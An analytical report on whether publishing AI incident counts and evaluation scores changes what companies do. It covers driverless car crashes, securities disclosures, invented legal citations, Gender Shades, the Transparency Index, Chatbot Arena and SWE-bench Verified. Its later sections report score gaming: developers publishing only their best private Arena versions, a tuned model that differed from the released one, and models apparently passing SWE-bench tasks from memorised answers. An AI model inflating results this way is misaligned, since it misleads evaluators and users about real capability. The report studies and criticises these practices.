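Mengesha and colleagues are more cautious. They estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare the trends, which avoids some errors in the totals. For example, if editors record 5% of incidents every year and incidents fall by 20%, the count also falls by 20%, and the analyst does not need to know the share recorded. But a reporting effect is a change in that share, so this method cannot remove it. They recommend giving no answer when the evidence is too poor, for example when the plausible range for the amount of harm spans more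 than a factor of 100.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical corrections are not enough and that panels of experts should interpret the counts. As a demonstration, they read the driverless car entries in the database and identified Cruise's arrival in California in 2022 and its departure in 2023, both important changes in the number of cars on the road. This was a weak test because they already knew the history. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the count mainly reflect changes in miles driven. That may be reasonable for driverless cars, but an expert who makes this assumption cannot use the count to find out whether companies have started to drive less safely.

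## Have published AI incidents changed what companies and users do?

News of a single AI incident has sometimes changed what companies do, usually when a regulator or a court could also act. There is much less evidence that a running total of incidents has done so. A report of one crash names a company and often a fault, so a regulator knows whom to question and an engineer knows where to look. The AI Incident Database's total of 362 incidents for 2025 doesn't identify a company or a fault. A total can show that a problem is common, but someone still has to take responsibility for fixing it.

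### Two driverless car crashes

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber stopped its tests on public roads within a day, before any regulator told it to. About a week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there. Uber also let its California permit expire, and it settled with members of Herzberg's family before the end of the month.

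Uber's first decision could have been a response to the death, the news coverage or the prospect of a lawsuit. Toyota and Nvidia paused their tests on public roads that month, and their decisions are more informative because neither company had any part in the crash. They faced no liability for it and no regulator had ordered them to stop, so they most likely paused because of the news and worry about what might follow from it.

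When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two employees in each car instead of one and drove the cars more slowly. By then federal investigators had published preliminary findings that the car's sensors had picked up Herzberg about six seconds before impact. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and relied on the human operator to intervene, but the system did not alert the operator.

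Other developers could learn from findings like these. Richards and colleagues cite a study that used public reports to identify 24 technical, organisational and cultural sources of risk behind the crash. They note that the study was possible because transport regulators investigate accidents and publish the results, which almost never happens after other AI incidents.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Newspapers covered the collision the next day, but Cruise kept its driverless cars running for another three weeks. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later,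 Cruise paused driverless operations in every state.

The effects of publicity and of the regulator's order on Cruise are hard to separate, because the worst of the publicity arrived on the same day as the order. The publicity had lasted three weeks by then, but the early news reports did not mention the dragging, which became widely known only when the department announced the suspension. In California the order alone was enough to take the driverless cars off the road. Cruise also stopped in Texas and Arizona, where the order did not apply, and said that it needed to rebuild public trust. Fear of similar orders in those states would explain the decision equally well.

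In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) mentions this recall alongside two other changes that followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its My AI chatbot in 2023. Publicity may have contributed to all three changes, since regulators and claimants also read the news, but Meta also had the cost of the settlement to consider.

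### When no single company can respond

A regulator can take a robotaxi company off the road because the company is identifiable and needs a permit. Deepfakes are harder to stop because the person who makes a fake video of a politician selling investments is often anonymous and may be using free software that nobody can recall. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 3,828 incidents of malicious AI use, and the records for 1,706 of them (45%) list no organisation that provided or deployed the system.

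Abraham and colleagues describe driverless car incidents as going through cycles of crisis and recovery, while deepfake incidents rose to a higher level and stayed there. This difference is consistent with publicity leading to action only where somebody can act. But continued growth in the use of deepfake tools could also explain it, and Abraham and colleagues' adjustment for use removed most of the recent increase.

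Publicity about deepfakes seems to have shifted pressure onto lawmakers. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, produced the greatest demand for legislation. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and used the system led to little or no formal response. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This gives an identifiable company a duty to act even when the image's creator is unknown.

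News reports sometimes name the company involved. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. Within days, X temporarily blocked searches for her name, and Microsoft strengthened the safeguards on its image generator after journalists reported that people had used it to make such images. But anyone who wanted to make more could switch to another tool, so the number of deepfakes may not have fallen.

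Platforms also have less reason to act when other people bear the losses. In most of the fraud cases that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, a third party or a user had misused the company's system, for example to run deepfake adverts on Facebook. The victims lose money, while US law largely shields the platform from liability for what others post.

### What companies tell investors

Few companies explain publicly what they changed after an incident. Richards and colleagues saw tentative signs that, when companies did respond formally, they gave more substantial responses to organisations harmed by an AI system than to individual users. For example, a company might open a formal investigation if another organisation was harmed, but write a blog post if a user was.

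Securities filings offer a more systematic record. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must regularly describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. These filings are only a proxy for conduct, because a company can fix a fault without telling investors, or add a paragraph about chatbots to its annual report without changing the chatbots themselves.

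Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 incidents from three public databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. AI models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of each. For 1,901 incidents, a company that had provided or deployed the system had filings from both before and after the incident.

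In half of these cases (950), the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In another 44.5%, it disclosed that type of risk both times. In just 99 cases (5%), the company disclosed it only afterwards.

Even those 99 may include few real responses. Nearly two thirds of them date from 2023 or 2024, just after the release of ChatGPT, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were widening the range of AI risks they listed. If a company was already planning to add a warning about AI and employment to its next annual report, any dispute over AI and jobs in the meantime would look like the reason for the warning. Allmendinger and colleagues found that disclosure rose for many types of risk together, which suggests a common cause rather than reactions to particular incidents.

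In 845 incidents, the company had already disclosed that type of risk. Companies left the relevant passage unchanged after 45% of these incidents, and after another 44% they changed it without adding anything about that type of risk. Across all 1,901 incidents, only 23 (1%) led to a revision that referred to the product, technology or harm involved. Tesla's July 2022 filing, for example, named its Full Self-Driving feature after a fatal crash. Companies reported the incident itself 33 times.

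Chincholikar and Chawla found a similar result with a smaller sample in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (2026). They looked for 307 incidents at 21 companies in later filings, which named only four of the incidents (1.3%).

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. Someone whose privacy a company has violated can sue, whereas no individual has a claim for the damage that disinformation does to public debate. The pattern fits this explanation, but they could not observe what each incident cost. For a company as large as Alphabet, many incidents may be too small for investors to care about, however serious they are for the people affected. The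 study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

More disclosure would not necessarily make products safer. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies that warned investors about cybersecurity used to be more likely to suffer breaches later. That link weakened after the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings whatever their actual exposure. Warnings about AI may be becoming less informative in the same way. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% to 72%.

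### Share prices

A fall in the share price would give managers a reason to prevent the next incident. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, studied five US financial companies that had AI incidents. Shortly after the incidents, the companies' shares were on average 21% below the level normally expected. With only five companies, one large loss could account for most of that average, since a single company that lost 80% would contribute 16 of the 21 points. The rest of the industry lost 0.13% over three days.

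Investors seem to react less when an incident does not surprise them. A 2026 study by Jiang and others, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices moved less after an incident if the company had already disclosed the AI risks involved.

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied a much larger group of companies but a different kind of news. In the two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, shares in companies with poor environmental, social and governance ratings did about 4 percentage points worse than shares in companies with good ones. Ratings for privacy and data security mattered most. The study excluded technology firms and allowed for how much each company stood to gain from AI. Ceccarelli and Wang attribute the gap to investors' fear of future scandals at badly run companies that adopt AI.

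That is some evidence that investors care about harm from AI, though a product release is not an incident. All three studies measure what investors believed, and none shows that a company whose shares fell later changed its AI systems.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers can easily act on news about invented citations by looking up every case before they file a document. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had made up. The case became famous, and the programmer Simon Willison predicted at the time that the story would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. In a later blog post, *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

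By then a public count existed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches data analysis to law students in Paris, started a database in April 2025 to find out whether invented citations were a real problem. The database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It cannot include invented citations that nobody noticed.

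The count rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and had reached 2,334 by November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The table adds two totals from between those dates, one from Charlotin's own page and one from Vaquill, a legal technology company that put the number of US cases at 1,492.

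| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Lawyers and litigants had almost certainly begun to submit more invented citations, though better searching could explain some of the database's early growth. eDiscovery Today doubted that explanation, arguing that better searching would also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) supports this argument, since about 90% of the 712 decisions in the database at the end of 2025 dated from that year.

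Publicity did not stop the growth. Charlotin gave four or five interviews a week for the first six months, and courts kept finding new cases at an increasing rate. The number might have grown faster without the publicity, because more people were using AI every month. The database doesn't show how many lawyers read about *Mata* and then checked their citations.

Many of the people in the database were also unlikely to see the warnings. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They don't read the legal press and have no licence to lose. When a man representing himself in Western Australia cited nonexistent cases, the court dismissed his appeal but imposed no penalty for the citations.

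Publication can also lead people to find and report more cases. Charlotin invites readers to send in cases, and some judges have mentioned the database in their decisions. A judge who knows that more than 2,000 such cases exist may look up citations they would once have accepted unchecked.

In 2026 the number of cases appeared to start falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth quarter up to late November. The use of AI in legal work was growing over the same period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the decline is real, the number of cases per use has fallen by more than the total.

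Late additions could account for some of the decline. The four quarterly figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held only 712 at the end of 2025, so if the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, Charlotin has since found more than 200 older cases. If the third-quarter figure grew by the same proportion, it would reach almost 500 and there would be no decline.

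Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools for the fall, and the tools did have room to improve. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which specialised legal research systems gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. But the consequences for careless lawyers were also growing. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports a case in which a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. A 2026 change to one US state's court rules requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. Charlotin has also built software, based on the database, that checks references automatically.

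Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could separate these explanations, and the database records which group each case belongs to. Both groups use many of the same AI tools, but only lawyers face professional penalties. Cases should fall in both groups if better tools explain the decline, but mainly among lawyers if sanctions and publicity explain it. Even a clear result would not show whether lawyers had responded to the running total, to particular sanctions or to new rules.

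AI could also invent fewer cases without making fewer legal mistakes overall. Hicks points out that its errors include arguments that subtly harm the client, which are much harder for a court to spot than a nonexistent case.

### Counting when a human took over

California required every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to report its disengagements each year. A disengagement occurs when a car stops driving itself during a test because the technology has failed or the human driver needs to take over for safety. The companies produced these figures themselves, and journalists used them to rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

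A company can improve this figure without making its cars safer. It can test on quiet suburban roads, or tell its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which may make the tests more dangerous. It can also decide that a takeover was not necessary for safety and leave it out.

Apple's report for 2018 shows how much the disengagement rate depends on what counts as a disengagement. Under its original definition, Apple had roughly one disengagement per mile, far more than its competitors. Partway through the year, it started to count only "important" disengagements, those that could have led to a safety problem or a breach of traffic rules. Under the new definition, it had about one every 2,000 miles. There is no evidence that Apple changed its method because of the rankings, but a reader comparing the two figures without knowing about the change would have thought that the cars had improved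 enormously.

In early 2020 Waymo and Cruise both publicly criticised the measure, even though they ranked near the top. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt argued that it was a poor indicator of whether a car was ready to drive without a human, partly because companies tested in such different conditions. Waymo said the measure was not useful for comparing its system with others.

These examples show that the published rate could change when safety had not, but not that publication caused companies to test or report differently. Every company had to file a report, so there was no comparison group whose reports went unpublished. In April 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement reports with other data, including reports of specific system failures.

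### Mines and workplaces

In other industries, researchers have isolated the effect of publishing safety records. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, by Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), studied a 2010 US law that required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published these records online, so the law only put them in a document that investors read.

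Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to follow this rule with mines whose owners did not. The rule reduced citations for safety violations by 11% and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity fell by about 1%, which suggests that the mines were spending some working time on safety. The law passed a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. The comparison removes any effect the disaster had on all mines equally, but large listed companies may have reacted more strongly than others.

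*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found a much larger effect from publicity about individual employers. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers that had broken safety rules, generally when the penalty was above a cut-off of about $40,000. Employers with penalties just above and just below the cut-off are much alike, except that only those above it are likely to appear in a press release, so Johnson could compare what happened afterwards near the two groups.

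After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid trouble with their own workers, who might have read the same local news.

The employers who improved were ones the press release didn't name, much as Toyota and Nvidia paused their tests after Uber's crash. In both studies, the published information also named the company, and readers had some power over it because investors could sell their shares and workers could complain or leave. A national total of AI incidents doesn't identify a company or give readers that power, so its effect is probably smaller.

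Even an effect as large as the one in the mines would be hard to see in the AI Incident Database, where the count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If publication had prevented 13% of the incidents in 2025, the count would have risen by 78% without it. Readers could not tell from the published counts whether publication had prevented those incidents or had no effect.

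## Have published evaluation scores changed AI systems, or only the scores?

At least one published evaluation led companies to improve the products it named. But companies can also raise their scores on well-known tests without building better systems, and the evidence rarely shows how much of a rise comes from real improvement. Scores are still easier to study than incident counts, because a score usually belongs to a named product that researchers can retest after publication to see whether it has changed.

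### Error rates on the faces of politicians

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. Their audit, Gender Shades, covered products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They used photographs of members of parliament, of whom 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. All three products were nearly always right about lighter-skinned men, but they misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

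Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their findings privately in December 2017, and the *New York Times* reported them and named the companies in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, to the companies tested. In the table, the gap is each product's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest, in percentage points.

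| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |

Error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three companies that Gender Shades had named. Amazon's software, which Gender Shades had not covered, still misclassified 31.37% of these women, and Kairos's, also not covered, misclassified 22.50%.

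Amazon and Kairos are a weak guide to what would have happened without the publicity, because nobody had tested them in 2017. If Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women had been 50% that year, its software would have improved by 19 points, more than IBM's. The two companies were also not a random sample, since Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon after reports that it was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos because it had commented publicly on Gender Shades. Kairos knew about the problem and still had a high error rate, which suggests that awareness alone was not enough. But it was much smaller than IBM or Microsoft and may have had less data for fixing its software.

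Face analysis was improving in general, so some of these errors would probably have disappeared anyway. But general progress doesn't easily explain why all three companies released new versions within 190 days of receiving the results, or why IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced theirs. The timing and the references are better evidence of a conduct effect than the comparison with Amazon and Kairos. The largest improvement was for darker-skinned women, but this is weaker evidence because the products already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

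IBM released its new version 66 days after it received the results and two weeks after the newspaper article. Collecting new photographs, retraining the software and releasing it would normally take longer than two weeks, so IBM probably began before the results were public. It knew they would be published, and the prospect of bad publicity may have been enough to make it act.

### Better at faces, or better at those faces

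The auditors had not given their photographs to any company before the retest, but they had published enough detail for others to rebuild the set, and IBM made its own version. IBM reported that its new software misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women, while the retest found 16.97%. IBM's figure was about five times lower solely because it counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

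The researchers who ran the retest have since acknowledged that the products might do worse on a different set of faces. They also worry that companies will respond to a narrow audit by improving their products only for the task and groups it covers. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The earlier improvement may have been real, but the wider industry had not solved the same problem in a closely related task.

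The audit may also have contributed to larger changes. Campaigners and politicians cited it when they asked companies and regulators to restrict face recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the market, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling the technology to police, at least temporarily. These decisions followed nationwide protests over racial injustice, so it is unclear how much the audit influenced them.

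### A transparency score that rose and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. A company can earn one point for each of 100 indicators, such as stating how much data it used for training. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it then fell to 40.69.

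Some of the rise was a real effect of the index. For the first edition, researchers searched for information that companies had already published. For the second, they asked companies to write reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of this information was not very revealing, such as several companies' clarification that they had not used human labour to create training data. The average scores in the two editions also covered different sets of companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same 100 indicators but covered 14 developers instead of 10.

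The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because almost all the indicators changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from earlier ones, and 55 were new. Some of the adapted ones became stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by saying that its language model could generate text, but the new rules required a list of the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

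The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged about 22 points. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only about six points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole.

Fourteen companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, and the researchers prepared reports on six others from public information. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high, partly because they could disclose information that outsiders couldn't find. Mistral wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18. The score may have fallen partly because Mistral no longer supplied information. Mistral had also switched its main model from one that anyone could download to one it kept private.

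Six companies appeared in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |
| Average | 36 | 43 | +7 |

The two companies with the lowest scores in 2023 gained the most, and the two with the highest lost the most. Low scores may have embarrassed companies into disclosing more, while high scores gave them no reason to keep disclosing as much. Wan and colleagues similarly suggest that large companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. But the same pattern would appear even if companies didn't respond to the scores. A company that came first partly because the 2023 indicators happened to suit it would tend to fall when the indicators changed.

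Comparing individual disclosures avoids most of these problems. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs stated the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips it used, but for its newer model it gave only the type and the total hours of use. So publishing the scores did not stop some companies from disclosing less.

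IBM's score instead rose from 64 points to 95, the highest in the index's history. Almost all its disclosures copied the format of the researchers' examples. IBM was plainly writing for the index, but the information it published is real, so the score still measures what it is meant to measure. Customer demand may also have contributed to the rise. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which often want to know how a supplier built its model before they use it in their own products.

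### Private trials on a public leaderboard

Companies have stronger commercial reasons to publish scores for how capable their models are than for how risky they are. According to Wan and colleagues, 12 of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published tests of their main model's capabilities, but only four tested the model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Stanford HAI found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results from responsible AI tests.

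One of the best-known capability rankings is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard's statistical method gives each model a strength, written π, and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

π_A / (π_A + π_B).

It then converts the strengths to points. A model with 100 points more than another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

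*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had ten private versions in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories had none.

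Reporting only the best of several scores raises the published score even when the model versions tested are equally good. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. Each measured score depends on which visitors vote, and typically differs from the true score by about ten points. The ten scores will average about 1,200, but the highest will be around 1,215. If the company publishes only that one, it gains about 15 points through luck.

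To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the leaderboard's operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The higher-scoring version of the larger model may really have been better, at least in the opinion of the Arena's visitors.

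Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from the error even if the difference isn't statistically significant.

Arena had a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation combines gains from real differences in quality with gains from lucky votes. It argues that only the gains from luck are a distortion, because one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model. In Arena's own simulation of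 identical models, lucky votes added about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each.

Eleven extra points would raise a model's share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50% to about 51.6%. But many models have similar scores, so this could still move it up several places. The advantage shrinks as new visitors vote. If the leaderboard pools old and new votes, the advantage falls to about half once there are as many new votes as trial votes. For companies that had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena said it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

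Willison, the programmer who wrote about invented court citations, was disappointed that the operators' initial response did not address the fact that companies could withdraw the other versions without publishing their scores. Outsiders could have used those scores to judge how consistently a company builds good models. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

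A high score can also come from a model that customers cannot use. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, which puzzled users who had found it less impressive. The ranked version appears to have been a variant tuned for conversation rather than the one Meta had released.

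### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

A test can also stop working because its answers are public. SWE-bench Verified was for a time one of the standard tests of programming ability. It contains 500 tasks based on real bugs in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the bug, then writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if the code then passes tests that the model is not shown.

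OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and removed those that seemed unfair. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

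Engineers examined 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation" that the description never mentioned, so a programmer could repair the fault perfectly and still fail. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

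When OpenAI questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce parts of the original repairs or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over those six months. The scores alone cannot rule out that memorised answers caused the rise, though this evidence doesn't prove that they did.

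Publishing the scores may have contributed little to this problem. The projects' code was public before the benchmark existed, and developers commonly train models on public code. OpenAI did not accuse anyone of deliberately training on the answers. The benchmark's popularity may still have made the problem worse, because people discussed the tasks online and later models could learn from those discussions.

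The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. It also notes that in February 2026 it substantially upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the tasks. Such an upgrade can change a score even if the model stays the same.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, though it acknowledged that the test was "not perfect". OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers there, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. It also called for more tests that experts write privately, such as its own GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade the work. Such tests are slow and expensive to produce. OpenAI competes with the other companies that use these tests, so it has an interest in which ones the industry adopts.

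### Using a fresh test to find the real gain

A hidden or newly written test can show how much of an improvement is real. Suppose a developer's old model scores 60% on a published arithmetic test and its new model scores 85%. Researchers then write new questions of the same kind and give them to both models. If the old model scores 58% and the new one 70%, about 12 points of the 25-point rise on the published test are real improvement, and the other 13 are a change in the score alone.

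Both models need to take the fresh test because it might be harder than the old one. If only the new model took it, a fall from 85% to 70% could come from harder questions, memorised answers to the old questions, or both.

Singh and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles this comparison. They trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from Chatbot Arena, then gave each version two tests. The first, ArenaHard, consists of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and an AI judge compares each answer with one from another model, Llama 3.1 8B. The second, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

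| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Between the first version and the last, the win rate on ArenaHard rose by 26.4 points, while the MMLU score fell by 0.6. The gain on ArenaHard, whose questions resemble those in the training data, did not carry over to MMLU.

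Some of the 26.4 points may reflect real improvement, because the two tests measure different abilities. A model could become much better at answering people's questions without learning more academic facts. A fairer comparison would use new questions from people who had never visited Chatbot Arena. Arena also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human voters, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the leaderboard's, but the match might weaken once a developer trains on Arena data.

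The leaderboard's questions are less fresh than they appear, and new questions do not do much to prevent overfitting if they closely resemble old ones. Of the questions that Cohere's models received through the leaderboard in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that some models may have become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

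Outsiders cannot check hidden tests for mistakes, so they have to trust the organisation that holds the questions. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were open to anyone, yet OpenAI did not publish how many of the hardest ones were flawed until 2026. Similar flaws in a hidden test could last longer. A hidden test also becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it, because the developer can keep whichever version of its model scores best.

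### When chasing a score improves the product

Developers often have to improve their models to raise a published score. Arena's claim that any substantial rise on its leaderboard must come from a better model is too strong as a general rule, because Singh and colleagues more than doubled a model's wins on similar questions by changing its training data. But Arena estimates that luck in private testing adds only about 11 points, which is too little to explain a lead of 100.

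The early history of SWE-bench Verified also supports this view. OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release and became unreliable only as scores approached the top. Memorised answers alone are unlikely to explain the early gains, because lower-scoring models had also learned from public code. Customers pay for repairs to real software, so a developer that trains a model to do them well in order to raise its score also improves its product.

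A published score can reveal a problem that developers' usual tests had hidden. Before Gender Shades, darker-skinned people made up about 5% of one widely used collection of faces. A product that misclassified a third of them would have lost less than two percentage points of accuracy there, which a company could easily overlook. Gender Shades reported the error rate for each group separately, and the companies it tested reduced the largest errors within months.

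A gain in test scores is more likely to carry over to real use when the test resembles how people use the product. This supports using broad tests with realistic tasks, but none of this evidence gives a reliable estimate of how much of a typical gain carries over.

### Do scores speed up research or attract money?

Singh and colleagues write that benchmarks heavily influence which research people pursue and what investors fund, but they do not measure either effect. The claim is plausible, since a high ranking is easy to advertise and most investors cannot test a model thoroughly. A correlation between scores and investment would not be enough alone to show that rankings affect funding, because a developer with a better model would probably attract more money even if nobody published a ranking.

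The leaderboard seems to have influenced which versions companies put forward, and when. On 14 November 2024 a Google model took first place. An OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another version of Google's model regained first place the next day. Companies do not develop a new model in a week, so Singh and colleagues infer that Google had been testing several versions at once. The rivalry may have brought forward a release, but that would not mean it sped up the research.

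A high score could also help a company earn higher scores later. Arena shows the best models to visitors more often, and a developer that runs its own model receives the questions visitors send to it. The developer could then train its next model on those questions to raise its ranking. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 41 fully open-source models together had received less than 9%. The ArenaHard experiment shows that training on this data could work, but not that Google or OpenAI did it.

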